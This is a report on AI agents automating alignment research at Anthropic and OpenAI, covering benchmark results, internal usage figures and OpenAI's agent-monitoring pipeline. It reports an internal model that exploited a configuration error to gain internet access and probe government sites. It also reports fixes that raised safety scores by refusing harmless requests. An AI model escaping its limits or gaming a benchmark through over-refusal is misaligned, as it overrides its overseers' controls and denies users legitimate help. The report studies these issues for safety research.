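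The fixes also lowered scores for following instructions on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. These methods still passed the check because it could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. In the revised paper, Chen and colleagues describe general ability as "largely" preserved.

The results also depended heavily on people's choice of benchmarks. When agents worked on a single prompt-injection benchmark, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark and about as much on a second, but it closed only 2.0% on a third and made the model worse on a fourth. Three more teams each worked on one jailbreak benchmark, and on average their winning methods made almost no difference on the jailbreak benchmarks they had not seen. Some of the methods that Chen and colleagues rejected had improved their scores by making the model refuse harmless requests too.

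### The comparison with human researchers

Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of two and a half years in AI safety. Each contributor had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The team implemented the ideas and tested them on the same benchmarks. On all seven failures, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours.

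The agents were also cheap to run, at about $4 an hour each. Five agents working for 6.4 hours cost about $130, not counting the processors used to train the models. At the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid human researchers, one of their ideas could cost up to $1,200.

Anthropic does not treat this as a direct contest, mainly because the people could not revise their ideas, while an agent saw its score on each benchmark and could fix whatever was weakest. Being able to revise mattered a great deal because the total score was zero if any benchmark failed to improve. Every human idea for reward hacking and social bias scored zero, though some might have needed only a small correction.

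The agents' winning score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so it overstates how well the winning method works. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error with a standard deviation of 3 points, the highest score would be about 8 points too high on average. An error of that size could not explain the difference on jailbreaks, where the agents closed 67% of the gap and the best human idea closed 10%. It matters more on deception, where Anthropic puts the agents' best method 20% ahead of the best human proposal.

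On deception, the best human and agent ideas were very similar. Both used the model's own answers to train it to give the same honest answer with and without pressure. The human researcher concentrated on questions where the model gave in, while the agent used the matched true and false statements. Much of the agents' advantage may therefore have come from their ability to test and adjust their ideas. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people then refine what the agents find.

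### A weaker model training a stronger one

Anthropic also tried an arrangement closer to its long-term plan. It had Claude Sonnet 5 try to align a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 sets of training data in about 60 hours. The best set, with about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after Anthropic's full training.

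This is probably the most relevant result for a company that wants its current model to help align the next one. The comparison slightly favors the agent, though, because the agent chose its data using the same Petri audit that Anthropic then used to compare the two models. Anthropic's ordinary training also has to address many problems beyond the ten that the audit covered. In addition, Anthropic had already trained the early version of Opus 4.8 on some alignment data.

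Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements last through heavy reinforcement learning on other tasks. This gap is important because Pachocki has warned that such training can weaken well-behaved tendencies from pretraining. Chen and colleagues expect progress to slow on failures that appear only after days of work, because each experiment would take much longer. And when a failure is too new or rare to have a benchmark, the agents have no score to improve.

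### How much freedom the agents needed

Some of the smaller experiments bear on whether a more limited system could do the work, because they restricted what the agents could do.

In April the agents did much better when each started in a different direction, even a vague one. One agent's hint was to use interpretability tools, and another's was to give some training examples more weight. Without these hints, the agents soon settled on similar ideas, though they still reached almost three times the human score. In August, starting five agents from five different human ideas did not help. Their methods were more varied at first, but this difference disappeared after about 20 attempts. The hints may matter more on a problem like weak-to-strong supervision than on jailbreaks, where the agents already had a survey of well-known methods.

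While developing the April system, Wen and colleagues found that detailed instructions made the agents perform worse. They tried making the agents follow a fixed sequence of proposing ideas, planning, writing code, running a small test, training the model and analysing the results. This worked worse than having no set procedure, because an agent with an untested hypothesis had to go straight to a full experiment. Agents without the sequence first ran a quick experiment that used little compute. Giving agents a list of specific ideas written in advance also worked much worse.

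These findings count against one simple way of making a researcher narrow by task, which is to fix the order of its steps. The system then can't change course, which is a serious weakness in research. A better design might have a person or another program decide which bounded job comes next. Wen and colleagues also drew these lessons from development runs and did not confirm them at full scale.

Wen and colleagues had a similar objection to evolutionary search, in which a program keeps the highest-scoring ideas and varies them. Because the program uses only the final score, it may discard a good idea when training fails due to a wrong setting. A language model can read the training records, find the fault and try again. They added that agents based on language models improve as general models get better at planning and analysis, while evolutionary search does not.

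This is one of the few places where Anthropic's researchers compare a general model with a more limited method and explain why they prefer the general one. Their reason is good, but it concerns a search procedure that cannot read a training record, and a specialist language model trained on machine-learning research could presumably read one.

Restricting the agents' methods greatly reduced their progress on sycophancy. With a free choice of methods, agents closed 26.4% of the gap. When they could use only ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, they closed 4.5% with data they designed and 6.0% with existing public data. Allowing one more technique, which trains the model to stay close to a copy of itself, raised the figure from 4.5% to 18.7%. Each figure comes from a single run. The effect of such limits also varies with the task, since Sonnet 5 could choose only the training data and still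 did well on Opus 4.8.

### Research without a score to improve

The same general models did much worse on open-ended research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central questions of two unpublished papers to agents running on Claude Opus 4.8, the model from Anthropic's August study. One question, from a paper by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, was about how to control the personas that language models adopt, which is close to alignment research. The other was about detecting when data in tables no longer resembles the data a model learned from.

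Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run the model and additional money for processors. The papers' original authors then reviewed the results as they would a NeurIPS submission. They gave the paper on personas 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. This surprised nine of the study's eleven collaborators, who had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The original authors found the agents' early hypotheses similar to their own.

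The agents were much worse at deciding what to do with those hypotheses. They rejected their most ambitious ideas after weak tests on small, handmade datasets. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

Criticism did not help much either. An AI reviewer repeatedly rejected the drafts and raised many of the problems that the human experts later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and making smaller claims, when they needed to change the experiment.

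This complicates Anthropic's suggestion in April that many cheap experiments might make up for poor research taste, so that the main difficulty would be evaluating ideas rather than generating them. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the evaluation seems to have been fairly good, and the agents still could not find a better approach. But both papers were poor, so nobody knows whether the AI reviewer would have recognised a good one.

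Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. The reviewers may also have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, and nearly all the same problems appeared. These results describe the agents of mid-2026, and the team plans to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.

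Other groups' results show a similar split between tasks with a score and tasks without one. Kirgis and colleagues list a Prime Intellect project in which agents beat the company's human baseline at training a small language model quickly. Google DeepMind also gave AlphaEvolve a score to improve when it used the system to design probes for Gemini. In July 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that OpenAI does not mention this in the 81-page system card, its published account of the model's abilities and risks.

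Automated systems have had some success with open-ended papers. In 2025, the system AI Scientist-v2 submitted three papers to a conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Kirgis and colleagues consider such results weak evidence, because reviewers often disagree and a developer can submit many papers and report only those accepted.

### No narrow system for comparison

Anthropic's two studies compared their agents with people, with untrained models, and with similar agents that had different instructions or fewer resources, but not with a narrow system. The results show that a general model can do this kind of alignment research, but not that a general model is necessary.

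The general models worked on narrow tasks. People chose the problem, the models to train and the score to improve, so the agents never had to judge whether the problem was worth solving. These tasks only partly fit narrowness by task, because they were well defined but not short, and the agents planned their own work for days. The researchers also limited access by keeping the test data hidden from the agents.

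A narrowly trained system might have done much of this work. The agents' methods in April mostly used probability theory, consistency checks and signals from inside the student model. The winning method for deception used short lists of facts, such as capitals and chemical symbols, and several hundred general prompts from a public dataset, and the target model supplied the answers. Work on other failures probably requires more knowledge of people, but no experiment has measured how much. The Sonnet 5 result doesn't show what a narrower system could do, because Sonnet 5 is slightly less capable than Opus 4.8 but no narrower.

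Kirgis and colleagues' results also weaken the idea that broad knowledge is enough for the fuzzy parts of research. Opus 4.8 had knowledge far beyond machine learning and still chose poor experiments. It did best at engineering, which is also the work a specialist model could most plausibly take over.

Anthropic has published the code for both of its studies, so another group could run the same tasks with a model fine-tuned for research and see whether it does better. Testing a model trained narrowly from the start would cost far more, because it would need its own pretraining.

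## Which models the developers' own researchers use

In Anthropic's two studies, agents were left to work on a research problem for days. Most of the AI help inside these companies is more ordinary, such as a coding agent finding a bug, running an experiment or explaining a colleague's code at a researcher's request. Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on this everyday use, but nearly all of the figures cover research and engineering staff together, so it is hard to tell how the safety teams use AI.

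### What Anthropic's staff hand to Claude

In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 records of staff sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent. Anthropic (2025) reported that people used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier, and thought it made them 50% more productive. More than half said they could "fully delegate" at most 20% of their work.

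In the interviews, staff said they delegated tasks that were easy to check, well defined or boring, and code whose quality didn't matter much, such as "throwaway debug or research code". They kept high-level design and decisions that needed taste for themselves. So they mostly used a general model for narrow tasks. They learned from experience which tasks to trust it with, and many expected to delegate more as models improved.

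Anthropic's questionnaire, the *Claude at Work Survey*, asked for each person's team and how much of their role was research. Anthropic could therefore have reported the safety researchers' answers separately, though the group may have been too small. It did split the session records by team. Front-end development (building the part of a program that users see) made up 7.5% of the Alignment & Safety team's Claude Code use, the highest share of any team. The team often did this work to make charts of its data. The safety team was therefore using the same product as everyone else, partly for jobs it might otherwise have lacked the time or skill to do.

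The survey's productivity figures are weak evidence. Respondents gave their names, and people who liked Claude may have been more likely to reply. About half the respondents answered an open invitation on Anthropic's internal chat. Anthropic contacted the other half directly, and 31% of the people it contacted this way replied.

A later poll produced a much larger estimate. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with working without any AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, criticised a different Anthropic staff survey in its May review of the company's February risk report. It objected to the survey's sample size and the framing of the questions, and noted that people struggle to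 give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

In late 2025, Leike informally polled alignment managers, and their answers implied a gain of between 11% and a third. This is one of the few estimates for safety work alone, and it is far below both staff surveys. The managers were asked a different question, how many staff they would trade for the tools, which may have made them more careful.

### Counting code and rating work

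Anthropic attributes to Claude more than 80% of the lines of code it merged into production in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders have also given a figure of 90% or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. In January a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company-wide figure was between 70% and 90%. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* had disputed an earlier version of the 90% claim.

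The production figure could easily miss much of what a safety team does, because researchers often write code for one experiment and never merge it. Leike's statement that Claude writes almost all of his team's research code suggests that Claude's share of research code is, if anything, higher. But a count of lines doesn't show who chose the experiment. Anthropic makes a similar point about its engineers, who merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity.

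Anthropic introduced the R&D Automation Index in September 2026 to measure who leads its AI research and development. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic examined Slack messages and other internal records and rated the work from AL0 to AL5. At AL4, Claude "leads" by completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. In August, 26% of the work was at AL4, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic found no area in which Claude worked fully autonomously.

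The index covers AI research as a whole, but alongside it Anthropic published two figures for safety's share of computing power. In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power for AI research, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. For research carried out by AI itself, the share was about 12%.

These two figures allow a rough inference. Let *s* be the share of all research computing that AI-driven research uses. Then the share of safety computing that is AI-driven is

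0.12*s* / 0.06 = 2*s*

If AI-driven research used 20% of all research computing power, for example, it would use 40% of the computing power for safety research. By this measure, Anthropic's safety work relied on AI about twice as heavily as its research overall. This may be because the rest of the company's research includes very large training runs that people start themselves. The figures come from a single week, and Anthropic counted computing power as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally.

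Few other measurements make this distinction. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, warn that existing data may not show whether automation speeds up capabilities more than safety, and propose new measures to track this. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop in July 2025, defines AI R&D as work that improves the capabilities of AI systems, so a survey that used this definition would leave out most alignment research.

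### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind have disclosed

OpenAI measured how much its staff use agents and how often the agents succeed. By mid-August 2026 the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at the prices outside developers pay, and the top tenth were each using more than $7,000 worth. Agents ran for a total of 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. OpenAI counts anyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including managers and people who build infrastructure, and it doesn't report safety researchers' use separately.

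To measure success, OpenAI had an AI classifier examine the sessions, and left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. The agents' record without help is worse than this suggests, because the figure leaves out failures. If 70% of such tasks succeeded and 55% of the successes needed help, agents would have completed only about 32% of them alone. (Both percentages are invented for the example.)

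Anthropic uses a stricter definition, counting a session as successful only if Claude clearly did what the user asked without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. Another copy of Claude judged the sessions, so both companies rely on AI to judge their models' work.

OpenAI also reported that high-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the text its agents produced. That fraction probably understates the agents' influence on planning, since a decision to drop an experiment takes one sentence and the code for the experiment may take thousands of lines. Still, OpenAI wrote that people set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

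The evidence for Google DeepMind consists of examples. Its safety team has described agents that report how a model's behaviour changes after training, and it has used AlphaEvolve to design probes. These examples show that some safety projects use Gemini, but not how many people use it or for how much of their work. A company-wide share of AI-written code, like the figure of about 30% that Microsoft's chief executive gave in April 2025, would not measure this either, because at a company of Google's size it would mostly reflect products unrelated to alignment.

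### Products, previews and research models

The models in these figures are general-purpose, and most are products. The best models available to Anthropic's staff at the time of the 2025 survey were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which customers could also use. In 2026, before the release of Mythos Preview, Anthropic's staff worked with it as a general-purpose model that the company was preparing for others.

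OpenAI's researchers use Codex, the company's commercial coding agent. A reporter for The Information asked Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, about progress towards an automated research intern. Brown said he would choose GPT-5.6, then the company's latest announced model, over a human intern for most tasks. This is one researcher's preference, but it suggests that the automated intern was a general-purpose model doing research tasks rather than a separate system.

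OpenAI also uses unreleased models internally. Its researchers were running experiments on Astra weeks before customers could use it. The incident that led to the September pause also involved an unreleased model, which NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* calls an internal research model. The article doesn't explain what the model was for, and "research" may mean only that OpenAI was still experimenting with it.

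Anthropic's December 2025 staff study and June 2026 essay don't describe a model made only for safety research, and neither do OpenAI's posts of 18 August and 6 September 2026. The companies have built critics and oracles for parts of that research, but the figures on daily use don't list them separately.

OpenAI does use small specialised detectors every day in another kind of safety work, which is watching its own agents. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how this works:

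1. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces.
2. When a classifier finds something suspicious, it passes the case to automated investigators, which use more computing power to examine the agent's actions and any reasoning they can read.
3. If the system finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it alerts staff. They have 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false, and otherwise they are expected to pause the activity.

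All this monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it covers. Running the most compute-intensive investigator on every token would presumably use far more.

### Why sharing one model is cheap

The same trade-off may explain why researchers use general models, though neither OpenAI's September report nor Anthropic's June essay gives cost as a reason, so this is an inference. Leike was right that an internal researcher doesn't have to compete in the market, but somebody still has to pay for it. A company trains a general model once and uses it for customers, engineers and safety researchers, so the safety team's use adds only the cost of the computing power to run it.

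Suppose a specialist model costs *T* to build and *c* to run on one task, while the general model costs *g* to run on the same task. If both do the task equally well, the specialist pays for itself after

*T* / (*g* − *c*)

tasks. If it costs $100 million to build and saves $8 a task, it has to complete 12.5 million tasks. If a better general model replaces it after six months, that is about 68,000 tasks a day. A fine-tuned version of the general model that cost $100,000 and saved as much per task would need only 12,500 tasks in total. These prices are illustrative, but they show why the economic explanation is much stronger against training a narrow model from scratch than against fine-tuning. They also show why detectors that run on every token are worth building.

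General models improve quickly enough for this to matter. Anthropic asks each new Claude model to speed up code that trains a small AI model. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. A specialized model that had comfortably beaten Opus 4 could have been obsolete within a year, although the size of the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the original code is.

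The improvement in research judgement has been smaller. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone in an unhelpful direction, and asked various models what they would have done next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, compared the suggestions with the researcher's choice. It judged Opus 4.5's suggestion better 51% of the time and Mythos Preview's 64%. But on 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. So a safety team that waits for the next general model can expect a lot more help with engineering, but probably a smaller gain on the fuzzy decisions that hold alignment research back.

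A separate system would have other drawbacks. The developer would have to collect training data for it, keep it secure and give it its own monitoring, since a detector that reads one model's internal activity won't necessarily work on another. The system could also need a lot of computing compared with what safety research gets now. If safety receives 6% of Anthropic's research computing, as it did in the sample week, a specialist that used 3% of research computing would take half of safety's share, unless the company drew on another budget.

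But the economic argument may weaken as researchers use more AI. In a group of 1,000 researchers with the usage OpenAI reports, the top 100 would each use at least $7,000 worth of AI a day and the next 400 at least $600. That comes to at least $940,000 a day, or about $235 million over 250 working days. OpenAI's own costs are presumably below the prices it charges, and a specialist model could take over only some of the work. Even so, at this scale a cheaper model for routine research tasks could plausibly pay for itself.

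A company could also fine-tune a separate version of its model on internal code and records, though it would be unlikely to want to sell that version to customers. This could help with what one Anthropic employee called a "cold start problem", in which Claude lacked the employee's knowledge of how the team's code worked, and explaining it took longer than doing the job. Agents that can search the records may have made such fine-tuning less necessary since 2025.

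### What stops when a company restricts its best model

A safety team that uses a shared model for its research can also lose access to it because of something the model did elsewhere. OpenAI restricted its most capable models twice in the summer and autumn of 2026.

After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing any work in which they could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case what could resume. On 18 August, many projects involving Astra were still waiting to move to more secure environments. OpenAI wrote that it was moving safety and alignment work first. This implies that the restrictions had also delayed some safety research, but OpenAI didn't say how much, for how long, or whether any of it involved agents acting as researchers.

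In July, OpenAI shut down the service that all the training environments shared, so a separate alignment model would not have helped if it had run code in the same clusters. From August on, OpenAI applied its strictest rules to Astra and to models and other work related to cyber security. It required the new monitoring for training and evaluations with tools only if the model was at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. A separate research system with weaker hacking skills might therefore have kept working under lighter rules. A comparison of training costs leaves out this practical advantage of a limited system.

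An older general model offers some of the same protection at almost no extra cost. OpenAI's researchers fell back on other models in August, and Anthropic's automated researchers ran on Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8, so useful alignment research does not always need a company's newest model. Researchers lose more by using an older model when their work depends on the newest model's abilities or when they are studying that model.

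OpenAI announced the second pause on 25 September, after an internal model exploited a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (quoted in Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). NDTV reported that training and internal use of the most capable models resumed on 1 October.

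The press reports don't mention whether automated alignment research stopped during those six days, and they don't describe an exemption for it. Any such research that relied on tool use by the most capable models presumably stopped or switched to weaker models.

At least one kind of automated safety work did continue, as teams of agents tested OpenAI's sealed environments. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the agents found flaws that nobody at the company had known about, and OpenAI fixed them. The agents also found a security hole in Brotli, a data compression tool that much of the web uses. OpenAI therefore relied on agents to help establish that it could safely resume using its agents.

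This reliance will probably grow. OpenAI expects models to soon do most of its security work, including defence against other models, and it expects to have to "hit pause" again. Each week, an automated system at Anthropic flags about 100,000 records of agent activity for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person. If Anthropic had to switch off the models that do this review, its staff could not read the rest themselves.

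People may also become less able to take over from the models. Some of Anthropic's engineers worried in 2025 that they were losing the coding skills they needed to supervise Claude. At OpenAI, several teams have held sessions to help researchers with failing experiments, but attendance has fallen as agents have started doing the troubleshooting, and one team has stopped holding the sessions.
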